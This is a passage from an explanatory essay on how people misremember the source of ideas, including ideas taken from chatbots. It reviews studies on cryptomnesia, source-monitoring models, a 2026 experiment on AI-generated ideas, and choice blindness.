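If she did stop, she could catch the mistake in two ways. *Individual Differences in Disqualifying Monitoring Underlie False Recognition* (Ball, Robison and colleagues, 2021) takes the distinction between them from the memory researcher David Gallo. In *disqualifying monitoring*, a person recalls a fact that rules an origin out. For example, a vivid memory of Frank talking to Paul at a party has to be wrong if Frank was out of town that night. Similarly, the woman might recall that she had never thought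 about the market for her skills before that evening. In *diagnostic monitoring*, she asks whether the memory is as detailed as it should be. If she had worked out the point about skills herself, she might expect to remember what prompted it.

When none of this settles where the thought came from, she has to guess, and she will probably go by whether the argument sounds like her. That process usually gives her the right answer, and it doesn't feel any different when it gives her the wrong one.

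### What a chat window does to the cues

A text conversation with a chatbot leaves fewer cues about where an idea came from than a face-to-face conversation with a friend. There is no voice or face to remember. Remembering the setting doesn't help much either, because every conversation with the chatbot takes place in the same window, on the screen where the user also writes her own notes.

People make more source errors when material from two sources is more similar in meaning or appearance, so the echo of her own phrasing that Konigsberg described is a problem here too. They also make more when they focus on their own emotions during an event instead of its details, which a conversation about whether she is brave encourages her to do.

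Effort may be the most misleading cue, because the user works hard during the conversation. She writes messages, rereads the replies, raises objections and asks for a better version. This work leaves memories of thinking, many of them attached to content she didn't produce.

Text does have some advantages, though. Garrison and colleagues found that volunteers were better at identifying the words they had supplied when the word pairs appeared on a screen than when they came through headphones, probably because silent speech resembles heard speech more than it resembles print. Print should therefore help the woman tell the chatbot's replies from what she silently thought while reading them. That advantage may shrink once she types her thoughts, because they then become print too. The volunteers never typed anything, so the study didn't test this. A chat also leaves a transcript that she can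 check.

These studies used words and shapes, so applying their findings to arguments is an extrapolation. The next section covers experiments on ideas, including one that tested people a week after they had worked with a chatbot.

### Why producing an idea helps memory, and when it doesn't

People remember material better if they produce it themselves. Norman Slamecka and Peter Graf named this the *generation effect* in 1978. Someone who completes "rapid – f___" will remember "fast" better than someone who reads both words. Garrison and colleagues also found the effect with their word pairs. Recognition (correct identifications minus false alarms) was 89.8% for words the volunteers had supplied and 82.8% for words they had been given.

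Generating something yourself sometimes helps you remember its source. In *Testing continuum models of psychosis*, Garrison and colleagues had 44 people say word pairs either aloud or silently and asked them 15 minutes later which they had done. The participants were chosen because they scored high or low on proneness to hallucinations. Both groups did better on pairs they had completed themselves than on pairs they had only read. The average sensitivity scores were 1.68 for completed pairs and 1.04 for read pairs, which correspond to about 80% and 70% correct for someone with no preference for either answer.

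But generating a response can also impair memory for source. Patricia Jurica and Arthur Shimamura (1999) staged a simulated conversation in which three faces on a computer screen either made statements or asked participants questions. Participants remembered topics better when they had answered questions about them, but were worse at remembering which face had raised those topics. A plausible reason is that coming up with an answer takes attention away from whoever is asking.

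Something similar could have happened to the woman if the chatbot had asked, "What will your skills be worth in three years?" instead of telling her about skills. She would have worked out the answer herself and would remember it well. She might easily forget that the chatbot had asked the question, even though it steered her toward leaving, much as Socrates's diagonal steered the boy toward the right square.

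Effort also stops being a useful cue when a person puts it into everything. If the woman came up with three reasons and the chatbot with two, and she worked carefully through all five, she may remember them all and still be poor at telling which were hers. Accuracy can fall a long way when imagined and external material are alike. Finke and colleagues cite a study in which people told line drawings they had seen from ones they had imagined about 95% of the time, and another in which accuracy was only 56% for letters of the alphabet. This may be because imagined letters come easily and look much like printed ones, but the two studies differed in many other ways.

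### Separating memory from guessing

An experimenter could give the woman a list of the ideas from her conversation and ask her to label each one "mine" or "the chatbot's". Her score would depend on both her memory and her guesses. To separate the two, psychologists use *multinomial models*, which assign a probability to each hidden step that could lead to an answer. William Batchelder and David Riefer developed such models for source monitoring in 1990.

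The simplest version, for ideas she recognizes, has two steps. With probability *d* she remembers the source and answers correctly. Otherwise she guesses, and says "mine" with probability *g*. So

$$P(\text{"mine"} \mid \text{her idea}) = d + (1-d)g$$

$$P(\text{"mine"} \mid \text{the chatbot's idea}) = (1-d)g$$

Suppose *d* is 0.4 and *g* is 0.7. She then claims 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 82% of her own ideas as hers, and 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of the chatbot's. She has no false memories in this model, so whenever she claims one of the chatbot's ideas, she is guessing.

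Suppose the experimenter reports only that the participant correctly claimed 82% of her own ideas. This figure alone can't show how much she remembered, because a person with *d* = 0.8 and *g* = 0.1 would get the same figure, and so would someone who remembered nothing and said "mine" 82% of the time. The experimenter also needs the rate at which she claimed ideas that weren't hers, which was 42%. Subtracting this from 82% gives *d* = 0.4, and dividing 0.42 by 1 − *d*, or 0.6, gives *g* = 0.7.

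Overall accuracy isn't enough either. If half the ideas on the list are hers, her accuracy is (1 + *d*)/2, or 70%, whatever *g* is. Someone with the same memory who guesses "mine" only 30% of the time would also score 70%, but would claim just 18% of the chatbot's ideas and attribute 42% of their own to the chatbot. With an unbalanced list, guessing alone can even produce a high score. If 80 of 100 ideas were hers, the woman would get about 77 right, while someone who remembered nothing and claimed every idea would get 80.

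The model also helps explain the opening section's puzzle of why people attribute their own words to others in some experiments and claim other people's words in others. In Garrison and colleagues' self-or-experimenter test, participants correctly identified about 89% of the word pairs they had spoken and 96% of those the experimenter had spoken. Those figures give a *d* of about 0.85 and a *g* of about 0.27, so when participants didn't remember who had spoken, they guessed "me" only about a quarter of the time. Johnson and Raye called this the "it had to be you" effect. People assume they would remember producing something, so if they don't, they credit someone else. In a conversation about her own life, the woman may well make the opposite assumption. People could therefore guess differently in the two kinds of experiment even if they remember equally well in both.

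The simple model assumes that she remembers the source of her own ideas and of the chatbot's equally well. If the two probabilities differ, there are three unknowns and only two rates, so the experimenter needs more data or another assumption. The model also treats memory as either correct or absent. If she thought over the chatbot's argument on the train and the effort now makes it seem like hers, she isn't really guessing, but the model would mostly count her error as a higher *g*.

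### Two feelings that mislead

*Processing fluency* is the ease with which a person reads, recalls or understands something. Larry Jacoby and colleagues showed in *Becoming Famous Overnight* (1989) how people misread it. Participants read a list of names, such as Sebastian Weisdorf, and were told that none of them were famous. Participants then judged whether various names were famous. Right after reading the list, they could reason that any name they remembered from it was not famous. A day later, they called the listed names famous more often than equally obscure names they had never seen. The listed names still came to mind easily, but participants had forgotten why and took the ease as a sign of fame.

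People can correct for this when they see the cause. In another 1989 experiment, Jacoby and Kevin Whitehouse flashed a word just before each word of a recognition test. When the two words matched and the flash was too brief to notice, participants more often claimed to have studied a word that was new. When the flash was long enough to see, the effect reversed, apparently because they attributed the ease to the flash.

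A chatbot's prose is easy to read throughout, and the woman has no hidden flash to discover. If an argument comes to mind readily a week later, she could attribute that to good writing, to the argument being sound, or to having believed it for years, and only the last would make her claim it as her own. Jacoby's participants misjudged fame and prior exposure, not who had thought of an idea, so there is better evidence that fluency causes false familiarity than that it causes false ownership.

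The sudden feeling of insight in an "aha" moment can be even more persuasive. Ruben Laukkonen and colleagues tested this with 300 participants in *The Dark Side of Eureka* (2020). Participants read factual claims with one word scrambled, such as "ithlium is the lightest of all metals". They tried to unscramble the word, then rated how true the claim was. They rated claims as truer when they had solved the anagram, even if the claims were false. The effect was strongest when they reported an aha moment (about 0.63 standard deviations). Unscrambling "ithlium" into "lithium" gives no evidence about how heavy lithium is.

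*Irrelevant Insights Make Worldviews Ring True* (2022) repeated the anagram test with claims that people can't simply look up, such as "people's core qualities are fixed". Among 3,000 participants, including those in a direct replication, solving the anagram with an aha moment again made the claims seem truer. In a second experiment, with 1,564 participants, the effect appeared only when people had the aha moment at the same time as they encountered the claim.

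Solutions to puzzles that arrive with an aha are usually correct, so it is reasonable to trust the feeling. But people can also attach it to a claim that didn't cause it. When the chatbot tells the woman that she has "outgrown" the role, she may suddenly recognize a good word for her months of vague boredom. If that feeling of insight spreads to the claim that she should resign, she will be surer of that too, and it will seem like something she has just realized. However, Laukkonen and colleagues measured how true the claims seemed to participants and didn't ask them whose ideas they were.

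### Confidence, and when people do well

Confidence is a less reliable guide to a memory's source than the two-step model implies. Under that model, the woman would be certain about the 40% of ideas whose source she remembered and would know she was guessing about the rest, getting about half of them right on a balanced list. In laboratory source tests, people are generally right more often when they feel surer, but their confidence doesn't always match their accuracy. Jon Simons and colleagues (2010) found that patients with damage to both parietal lobes were about as accurate as healthy people at remembering sources but much less confident. Chad Dodson and colleagues (2007) found that older adults made more high-confidence source errors than younger adults who were equally accurate overall.

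Trusting one's memory in general, as distinct from being confident about a particular answer, doesn't seem to help much. *How does memory self-efficacy affect source memory within a reality monitoring task?* reports that people who trust their memories more do better on reality monitoring tasks, but that accuracy did not change when the experiments shifted that trust.

The woman's confidence probably depends on the same features as her judgment. If traces of effort make the chatbot's argument seem like hers, they will also make her feel sure that it is, so good calibration on word lists doesn't guarantee good calibration after a long conversation about her own life.

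People can often tell where a thought came from, and taking part in a conversation helps. In *Reality monitoring vs discriminating between external sources of memories* (Raye and Johnson, 1980), two students took turns saying single words while other students listened. The speakers were later better than the listeners at identifying who had said what, both when they chose words fairly freely and when specific cues limited their choices. Healthy adults also do well when the test comes soon, when they paid full attention the first time, when they have time to answer, and when their own contributions differ in kind from everyone else's. Garrison and colleagues' high scores came from tests given within minutes. The woman paid attention and took part, but a week passed and the chatbot's contributions were a lot like hers.

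Whether people identify the source of a memory also depends on the question they think they have to answer. Lindsay and Johnson (1989) showed people a picture and then gave them a text that mentioned objects not in it. When the test asked only whether they had seen each object in the picture, people often accepted objects they had merely read about. When it asked whether each object came from the picture, the text or both, the error disappeared, so people had information about the source but hadn't used it in the first test. Similarly, the friend's "why" didn't prompt the woman to use the information she had about the source of her view.

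Comparing sources directly also helps some children. In *The role of executive function in children's source monitoring*, Earhart and Roberts (2014) gave 263 children aged four to eight a live science demonstration and a story, and tested them four to seven days later. Children aged four to six were more accurate when the interviewer asked about both sources together rather than one at a time. The seven- and eight-year-olds did equally well either way, perhaps because they already compared the sources without being prompted.

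## How often do people claim ideas that came from someone else or from a machine?

If the woman believed what she told her friend, hers was a minor case of *cryptomnesia*, or unconscious plagiarism, which means presenting someone else's idea as one's own in the belief that it is. In 1976, a US judge ruled that George Harrison had subconsciously taken the melody of "My Sweet Lord" from "He's So Fine", a hit for the Chiffons. We can't tell from court cases how common this is, because nobody counts the borrowings that go unnoticed. In a laboratory, an experimenter can record who said what and compare it with what people later claim.

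### Taking turns

Alan Brown and Dana Murphy introduced the standard experiment in 1989. It has three steps:

1. People in a group take turns naming members of a category, such as sports, and try not to repeat one another.
2. Each person then tries to recall the answers she gave herself, leaving out everybody else's.
3. Finally, each person comes up with new answers that nobody in the group has given.

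In experiments on plagiarism, a participant plagiarizes if she lists another person's answer among her own or offers an old answer as a new one. *The Eureka Error* (Preston and Wegner, 2007) puts the rate at about 3 to 9%. According to a book passage quoted in The Marginalian (2014), nearly all the plagiarized answers came from other students, and people plagiarized more when writing than when speaking.

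Some of the repeats in step 3 must be coincidences, since anyone who needs another sport may think of hockey independently. In *Giving and stealing ideas in memory*, Hollins, Lange and colleagues (2016) accept that the rates in both steps were above chance, but object that Brown and Murphy required people to recall as many answers as they had originally given. Someone who remembered only three of her four answers had to fill the last space, perhaps with an answer she suspected wasn't hers. The original figures may include some claims that people didn't really believe.

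The rate also depends heavily on the task. In *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993), people took turns with a "computer partner" to find words in letter puzzles, and they plagiarized substantially more than Brown and Murphy's participants had. Older adults were more likely than young ones to claim other people's answers in a 2007 study by McCabe and colleagues, summarized in *Plagiarism and unethical practices in literature* (Sinha, Singh and Kumar, 2009). *Contexts of Cryptomnesia* (1999) reports three experiments in which false claims depended on how perceptually similar the sources were, on distraction, and on the setting in which people tried to remember.

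### People also give their ideas away

Brown and Murphy asked people to recall only their own answers, so their design can detect when people claim someone else's ideas but not when they credit their own ideas to someone else. Hollins and colleagues also asked people to recall their partner's answers, so they could detect both mistakes.

In one experiment, pairs of people took turns naming things such as fruits and kitchen utensils. A day later, and again a week later, they wrote down everything they remembered in two columns, one for their own answers and one for their partner's. After a day, they put 9.4% of the partner's answers they recalled in their own column, and 6.3% of their own answers in the partner's. After a week, the figures were 22.1% and 17.2%. The difference between the two kinds of error could be due to chance, but the increase over time was too large for that.

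In other experiments, people tried to list only their own answers or only their partner's. The proportion of mistakes was about twice as high in lists of the partner's answers. Hollins and colleagues attribute this partly to the generation effect, which makes people's own answers come to mind more easily, even when they are trying to remember someone else's.

This is evidence against the idea that cryptomnesia comes mainly from vanity, because people who wanted credit would take ideas more often than they gave them away. When people are given bare words and no chance to work on them, they seem to forget who said what, and over a week they forget a good deal of it.

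### Imagining an idea and improving it

People usually think about an idea for a while before they become attached to it, as the woman did on the train. Stark, Perfect and Newstead (2005), in *When elaboration leads to appropriation*, therefore added a stage to Brown and Murphy's procedure. After the group had produced its ideas, participants imagined some, thought of improvements to others, and simply heard others again.

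This and later studies have consistently found that imagining another person's idea doesn't make people more likely to claim it when they try to recall their own, but improving it does. In Perfect and Stark's *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall* (2012), groups of four students thought of unusual uses for everyday objects. One student might suggest using a brick as a doorstop. Another could then imagine the doorstop, or improve it by carving the brick, painting it and mounting it on cork to protect the floor. A week later, everyone tried to list their own original ideas. They were told not to guess and could leave spaces blank.

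For each type of treatment, a student could correctly recall up to 4 ideas of her own and falsely claim up to 12 from the rest of the group. In the first experiment, which 27 students completed, they falsely claimed on average:

- 0.26 ideas that nobody had worked on further
- 0.50 ideas that they had imagined, a difference small enough to be chance
- about 1.36 ideas that they had improved

Students claimed roughly one in nine of the other people's ideas that they had improved. But the average student recalled about 2.4 of her own improved ideas, so more than a third of the improved ideas on her list belonged to someone else. For ideas that nobody had worked on, the share was about 16%. A second experiment, in which students suggested ways to improve their course, their university and the city center, produced a similar pattern.

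Experiments have tested three possible explanations for why improving an idea has this effect, and the results didn't support any of them. The first is that improved ideas are richer in detail, which people take as a sign of ownership. But false claims didn't rise when participants imagined ideas that someone else had already improved. The second is that people claim good ideas. Perfect and Stark tested this in an earlier study by telling participants that judges had rated their group's ideas, although the ratings were arbitrary. The number of improvements a person made predicted false claims, and the rating didn't. The third is that people fit the idea to their own lives, for example by picturing the doorstop in their own hallway. The 2012 experiments were designed to test this, so half of the improvements were for the student's own use and half were for an adult over 65. The two kinds led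 to almost identical numbers of false claims.

The remaining explanation is the work of improving an idea, which is much like thinking of one. Both leave traces of mental effort that people use to recognize their own thoughts. In one study, people who improved someone else's idea twice falsely claimed it as their own up to 13 times as often as usual. Offering people money to avoid plagiarism didn't remove the effect.

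In a 2007 study, also summarized by Sinha and colleagues, Stark and Perfect replaced the recall test with one that asked people to judge the source of each idea. Improving an idea still led people to claim it falsely as their own. By contrast, the mistake in Lindsay and Johnson's experiment with pictures and texts disappeared when the test asked about sources. Someone who has improved an idea can check her memory carefully and still be misled, because she remembers working on it.

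Improving an idea may even reverse the usual mistake about whose it was. Hollins and colleagues describe a 2009 experiment by Perfect, Field and Jones in which people credited their own ideas to others more often than they claimed others' ideas, but did the opposite with ideas they had improved.

Preston and Wegner found that even irrelevant effort can contribute to people claiming someone else's answers. They had 26 students take turns with a partner solving anagrams such as OLCKC. Each anagram stayed on the screen for four seconds before the solution appeared. The students squeezed a handgrip whenever they saw a red dot. In a surprise memory test a few minutes later, students claimed to have solved 10.5% of their partner's anagrams if they had squeezed during the problem and relaxed when the solution appeared. With other patterns of squeezing, they claimed between 2.8 and 6.2%. Solving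 a problem normally feels like effort followed by relief, and students apparently took that feeling as a sign that they had solved the anagram themselves.

The woman may have felt something similar when she struggled to describe her situation, pressed Enter, and saw a clear argument appear. Her effort was more relevant than squeezing a handgrip, but it went into describing the problem, and the chatbot supplied the argument.

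### The same question with a chatbot

In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) tested memory for ideas produced with a chatbot. Their 184 participants, all from the United States or Britain, worked on eight practical problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans. For each problem, they first entered five ideas of a few words each, such as "promote eco-friendly materials". They came up with the ideas themselves for half of the problems and took them from a chatbot running GPT-4.1 mini for the other half. They then wrote one sentence explaining each of their 40 ideas, again using the chatbot half the time, which gave four combinations of idea source and sentence source.

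About a week later, participants saw their 40 sentences again, mixed with 20 new ones. Fewer than a tenth of participants had guessed that the study would test their memory. For each sentence, they said whether they remembered working on that solution. If they did, they also said whether they had come up with the underlying idea, and with the sentence itself, on their own or with AI support, and rated how sure they were.

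| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence | Confidence about the idea (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% | 91.5% | 85.2 |
| Chatbot | Participant | 37.7% | 79.0% | 80.0 |
| Participant | Chatbot | 64.0% | 80.0% | 80.3 |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 79.3% | 89.2% | 78.9 |

The second row resembles the woman's situation. Participants had taken an idea from the chatbot and put it in their own words, and a week later they said that about 62% of those ideas were their own, so their answers were less accurate than a coin toss. Zindulka and colleagues express the drop from the first row to the second as a 95% fall in the *odds* of a correct answer, from about 12 to 0.6. The odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong.

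People also made the opposite mistake. When they had supplied the idea and the chatbot had written the sentence, they credited the AI with 36% of those ideas. Their answers about who had the idea depended on who had written the sentence, so they weren't simply claiming extra credit for themselves.

To judge whose idea it was, participants relied about as much on who had written it up as on who had thought of it. When they had written the sentence themselves, they claimed 92% of their own ideas and 62% of the chatbot's as theirs. When the chatbot had written it, they claimed 64% of their own ideas and 21% of the chatbot's. Changing who wrote the sentence shifted the share they claimed by 28 to 42 percentage points, and changing who had the idea shifted it by 30 to 43.

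The influence in the other direction was much smaller. Where an idea came from changed people's answers about the sentence by 9 to 13 points. This makes sense because only the sentence was on the screen during the test.

### Memory or inference?

Zindulka and colleagues used the multinomial model described in the previous section to separate memory from guessing. They estimated that participants who recognized a solution remembered the source of the idea 39% of the time and the source of the sentence 62% of the time. When participants didn't remember, they guessed "on my own" 57% of the time for ideas and "with AI" 60% of the time for sentences, possibly because a bare idea resembles a thought and a polished sentence resembles a chatbot's output.

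But this model gives each participant one guessing rate for all ideas, whoever wrote the sentence. Applying the simpler two-step model from the previous section to each half of the table suggests that the guessing rate depends on who wrote it. For ideas that participants had written up themselves, they remembered the source an estimated 30% of the time, and when they didn't, they said "mine" 89% of the time. For ideas that the chatbot had written up, they remembered about 43% of the time, and when they didn't, they said "mine" only 37% of the time. This is a rough calculation from averages, but the difference in guessing is much larger than the difference in memory.

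There are two plausible explanations. As with improved ideas, participants may remember the work of putting the chatbot's idea into a sentence and conclude a week later that the idea was theirs. Or they may recognize their own prose and infer that they probably had the idea too. When deciding on a source, 58% of participants said they had looked at features such as tone, grammar and length. Zindulka and colleagues reply that participants must have been using memory, because they identified the source of sentences 79 to 92% of the time, while people usually do little better than chance at spotting AI-written text. That is only partly convincing, because recognizing one's own writing is easier than telling whether a stranger or a machine wrote something.

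In Perfect and Stark's experiments, participants saw only the names of the objects when they tried to recall their ideas, so they can't have relied on recognizing their own prose. Effort therefore probably explains part of the result with the chatbot too, though probably not all of it. An experiment that showed people only the original keywords, "promote eco-friendly materials", would help to separate the effect of effort from that of recognizing one's own prose.

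The distinction may not matter much for the woman. She has since explained the argument about skills to herself and to her friend, so she remembers it in her own words. Whether she judges by remembered effort or by familiar wording, she will tend to conclude that the argument was hers.

### How sure people were

Participants were almost as confident in the second row of the table as in the others. They rated their confidence there at 80 out of 100 but were right 38% of the time. For solutions that were entirely their own, they were about 11 points more confident when they were correct about the idea than when they were wrong. When they had written up the chatbot's idea, the difference was under one point and could have been zero, and confidence had a slight negative correlation with accuracy (−0.09). Someone who checked only the ideas she felt unsure about would have missed most of her mistakes.

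At the end, participants estimated how many sources they had identified correctly. On average, they overestimated modestly, by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences. More seriously, participants who gave high estimates for ideas had done hardly better than those who gave low ones.

They also remembered work they had never done. They claimed to remember working on 39% of the unfamiliar sentences about problems they had worked on, even though the researchers had made each one distinctive with an invented product name or something similar.

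### What the study can say about her conversation

The study had no human partner, so we don't know whether people would have been any better at remembering a colleague's ideas. The 62% isn't comparable with the 22% of partners' words that Hollins and colleagues' participants claimed after a week. Those participants had recalled single words and never written anything about them, so the difference could come from the task as well as the machine. The work on idea improvement suggests that much of the problem would remain with a human partner.

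The researchers also restricted how participants used the chatbot. Participants could only paste from it and delete, not type, to make sure that "AI ideas" really came from the AI. In ordinary use, people reword a suggestion, combine it with another, or give the chatbot half an idea and get a whole one back. That kind of work leads to false claims, so pasting may have made the source easier to remember than usual. Such exchanges also make it less clear whose idea it is. Participants could only choose between "on my own" and "with AI support", although someone who had asked the chatbot a clever question or picked the best of its suggestions might reasonably have wanted to say "both".

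The topics were deliberately unemotional and the chatbot had no instructions to flatter anyone, so the study doesn't show whether praise would increase false claims. Praise might not do so directly, since Perfect and Stark found that people weren't more likely to remember an idea as theirs when an arbitrary rating told them judges thought it excellent. It could still have an indirect effect by encouraging someone to keep developing the idea. The personal topic is a clearer reason for concern. One participant explained that they had credited themselves with most of the ideas about ocean plastic because they knew a lot about the subject. The woman knows more about her own job than anyone else does, so by the same reasoning she would credit herself with nearly everything said about it.

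Some false claims of authorship are deliberate. Zindulka and colleagues cite work by Draxler and colleagues on the "AI ghostwriter effect," in which people who feel little ownership of an AI-written text still avoid naming the AI as its author. Participants in the memory study had nothing obvious to gain from claiming an idea about plastic waste, so it is more likely that they believed their claims.

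### Facts that people think they already knew

People often take information rather than ideas from chatbots, and they may not register the source of information at all. Metzger, Bühler and colleagues (2026), in *Who—or What—Told You?*, showed 101 German speakers 84 trivia statements, such as that volleyball was invented in Massachusetts. Each appeared in a simplified screenshot of one of six websites, three with AI-written content, such as ChatGPT, and three with human-written content, such as Wikipedia. The researchers asked participants to imagine preparing for a pub quiz, then gave them an unannounced test on which site each statement had come from.

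The test used people's mistakes to infer whether they had noticed what kind of source a statement came from. Someone who remembers that a machine wrote a statement, but not which machine, will guess another AI site. The mistakes showed almost no such pattern. Metzger and colleagues estimate that people who had forgotten the site remembered the category 0% of the time for AI content and 12% of the time for human content, although they were good at recognizing the statements themselves. They had also forgotten almost all the individual sites, so they may have ignored sources in general, not just AI ones.

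People can also remember where they read something and still say they already knew it. In *Learning Facts from Fiction* (2003), Elizabeth Marsh, Michelle Meade and Henry Roediger had participants read short stories that made claims about the world, some of them false, and later answer general knowledge questions. Participants often gave the false answers from the stories. They tended to recognize that their answers had been in the stories, but they also said they had known them before the experiment. Many can't have known the false answers beforehand, since people who hadn't read the false claims seldom gave those answers.

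The tests described so far would not detect this mistake. If asked where the point about her skills came from, the woman might correctly say that the chatbot made it, but add that it only told her what she already knew. She would then be treating the argument as one of her long-held beliefs and giving it whatever extra trust she gives them.

Searching the internet can inflate people's view of their knowledge, even on topics they haven't looked up. In *Searching for Explanations* (2015), Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil asked some participants to look up answers to questions such as how a zipper works, while others answered without the internet. Afterwards, the people who had searched rated their ability to explain unrelated things higher than the others did, even when their searches had found no useful answers. Emmaline Eliseev and Elizabeth Marsh replicated the basic finding in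 2023, comparing people who searched for explanations with people who only read them.

These participants weren't claiming any particular fact, so this is not quite cryptomnesia. Searching may make people feel generally well informed, even when it fails. Adrian Ward's *People Mistake the Internet's Knowledge for Their Own* (2021) reports eight experiments with 1,917 people that come closer to showing a mistake about source. People who had used Google to answer general knowledge questions were more confident in their own memories afterwards and predicted they would do better on a future test *without* the internet. That prediction makes little sense unless they were crediting themselves with some of what Google had supplied.

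Ward suggests that search engines blur the boundary between what people know and what they look up because they answer quickly and unobtrusively, and slowing the results down weakened the effect. Metzger and colleagues' participants saw each statement on a recognizable website, yet a short time later they had almost no idea which one. People might likewise forget what came from a chatbot, even though its answers appear in a separate part of the screen and read like somebody else talking.

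## Do people recognize their own reasons and choices?

Even if the woman remembered which reasons came from the chatbot, she might not know which ones convinced her. Psychologists have argued since the 1970s about how well people can know what convinced them.

### Four identical pairs of stockings

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson began the argument with *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), which claimed that people infer the causes of their judgments rather than observe them. In their view, someone explaining a choice looks for a plausible cause, much as a bystander would, and sincerely reports it. She will often be right, because the plausible cause is often the real one, but she has no better access to it than the bystander does.

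In one experiment, shoppers examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and picked the best. From left to right, the pairs received 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of the choices. According to Strandberg's *The malleability of political attitudes* (2020), the shoppers explained their choices by the quality or the knit, and none mentioned the position. When the interviewers asked whether position could have mattered, nearly all the shoppers said no.

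People can also blame something that made no difference. In another of the experiments, one group watched a film in peace and a second group watched it with loud construction work outside. The second group said the noise had spoiled the film, but rated it as highly as the first group did.

The stockings experiment shows that some shoppers were wrong to deny that position influenced them, but not which ones. About 25% would have picked the pair on the right even if position had made no difference, so many of the denials may have been correct. Position may also have worked by making that pair feel softer. In that case, a shopper who said "it felt softer" correctly reported what convinced her and left out only why it felt that way. The same could be true of the woman. If the word "brave" made the argument about her skills seem stronger, she can truthfully say that the argument convinced her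 without knowing that the praise mattered.

### Interpreting one's own thoughts

Nisbett and Wilson doubted that people know *why* they think what they do, but accepted that they generally know *what* they think. The philosopher Peter Carruthers doubts that people have any special way of knowing even that. Carruthers (2011) argues in *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive* that people use a single mental faculty to work out their own and others' beliefs and desires by interpreting evidence. In his view, they merely have some extra evidence about themselves, since nobody else can hear their inner speech or see their mental images. Carruthers (2009) allows in *How we know our own minds* that people can introspect perceptions and images, but argues that they can know their beliefs and other attitudes only through interpretation.

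Suppose the woman hears herself think, "I've outgrown this job." On Carruthers's account, she has direct access to the words but must interpret them as expressing a belief. If a friend had said them, she might have wondered whether he meant it, but she will almost always accept her first interpretation of her own inner speech. Carruthers suggests that the faculty relies on a shortcut, which is to assume that if someone thinks she is in a certain state of mind, then she is. This is useful for understanding other people, but when a person applies it to herself, it rules out the possibility that she is mistaken. The phrase came from the chatbot, but once she repeats it in her head, she may take it for her own judgment.

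Carruthers's main evidence comes from experiments in which students who oppose higher tuition fees write an essay in favor of them. The experimenters lead some students to feel that they chose freely to write it, for instance by having them sign a statement saying so, and others to feel that they had little choice. Afterwards, only the first group reports weaker opposition, or even support, although their essays are no better argued than the other group's. Carruthers thinks these students feel bad about having freely done something harmful, pick the questionnaire answer that eases the feeling, and then take that answer to be their opinion.

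A defender of transparency could reply that the students reconsidered tuition and changed their minds. Carruthers finds this unlikely because the result depends on what the experimenters ask first. If they begin by asking how important the issue is, students who earlier called it very important now call it trivial, and then oppose higher fees as much as before. He also argues that if the students knew what they believed, giving a different answer would feel like lying and make them feel worse.

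A more extreme case involves a patient whose surgeons had cut the connection between the halves of his brain. The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga flashed the instruction "walk" to the right half, and the patient stood up. The left half, which controls speech, had not received the instruction, but when Gazzaniga asked where he was going, the patient said he wanted a Coke. This is *confabulation*, a sincere but incorrect explanation of what produced one's choice or belief. According to Peters, Carruthers takes such cases to show that feeling as if one is looking inward does not prove that one is.

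A commentator on Carruthers's 2011 essay raised two good objections. First, people seem to know that when they say something in inner speech, they usually believe it, and it is hard to see how they could have learned this unless they sometimes knew directly what they believed. Second, people's mistakes about their own minds show that self-knowledge is fallible, which hardly anyone now denies, but not that it is *as* fallible as knowledge of other people's minds. Settling that would require comparing the two.

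### A trick with two photographs

Nisbett and Wilson compared groups of people, so they could rarely say that a particular person's explanation was false. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and two colleagues solved this problem with a technique from card magic. An experimenter holds up photographs of two women's faces, and the participant points to the one he finds more attractive. The experimenter has hidden a copy of each photograph behind the other. He lays the cards face down and slides over the one hidden behind the participant's choice, covering the chosen photograph with his sleeve. The participant picks up the face he rejected, and the experimenter asks why he chose it.

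Most participants explained the swapped choice as if it were their own. They objected in only 13% of the swapped trials, according to *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi and colleagues, 2025). *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* (Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues, 2013) reports that participants missed 79.6% of the swaps, presumably because it also counts people who mentioned the swap later as having noticed it. One participant said he liked the woman's earrings, although the woman he had chosen wasn't wearing any. Johansson and colleagues found that explanations of real and swapped choices were about equally specific, emotional and certain. At the end, they asked participants whether they would notice if somebody switched their choice in such an experiment, and almost everyone said yes.

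Johansson and colleagues called this *choice blindness*, in which a person fails to notice that her stated choice or opinion has been swapped for another, and often defends the substitute. Researchers have since found it when people choose jam by taste or tea by smell, and when they make financial decisions. But a choice between two strangers' faces hardly matters to anyone, and a person can easily forget which one she picked.

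### Swapped political opinions

During a Swedish election campaign, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues tested whether voters would notice changes to their own political answers (*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, 2013). Voters marked on a scale how far they agreed with statements about issues that divided the left-wing and right-wing parties. An experimenter watched and secretly filled in a second set of answers that favored the opposite side, then stuck it over the original. The voters went through the answers with the experimenter, explained some of them, and added them up to see which side they supported. They noticed no more than 22% of the altered answers, and 92% of them accepted the altered total.

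Many voters therefore argued for policies that they had rejected minutes earlier. In a 2018 study in Strandberg's thesis, researchers tested whether people go on believing such arguments. They altered answers in a similar way, then asked people to rate the issues again later in the session and a week later. Some participants had only confirmed the altered answers, while others had also given reasons for them. Participants corrected about half of the alterations. In both groups, opinions moved toward the altered answers and were still shifted a week later, but they moved considerably further among people who had given reasons. A second experiment with 232 people produced the same result.

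The experimenters decided who had to give reasons, so giving them probably caused the extra movement. The participants thought of these reasons unaided, so by the simplest account of ownership the reasons were entirely their own, but the position they were defending had come from somebody else. A chatbot could have a similar effect just by summarizing. If the woman writes that she has stopped learning, and the chatbot replies, "So you feel ready to move on," she may accept the stronger statement as what she said and start explaining why it is true.

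It is hard to predict who will catch an altered answer. In *Correction of Manipulated Responses in the Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Strandberg, Hall and colleagues, 2019), 118 people explained their answers to a political survey after the researchers had reversed three of them, and corrected 58.4% of the reversals. People were more likely to correct an answer if their original opinion was extreme. Their political awareness, enjoyment of hard thinking and commitment to the opinion didn't predict whether they would correct it. Someone who is half inclined to leave her job holds the kind of moderate view that people are least likely to correct when it is altered.

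### Judging one's own argument as a stranger's

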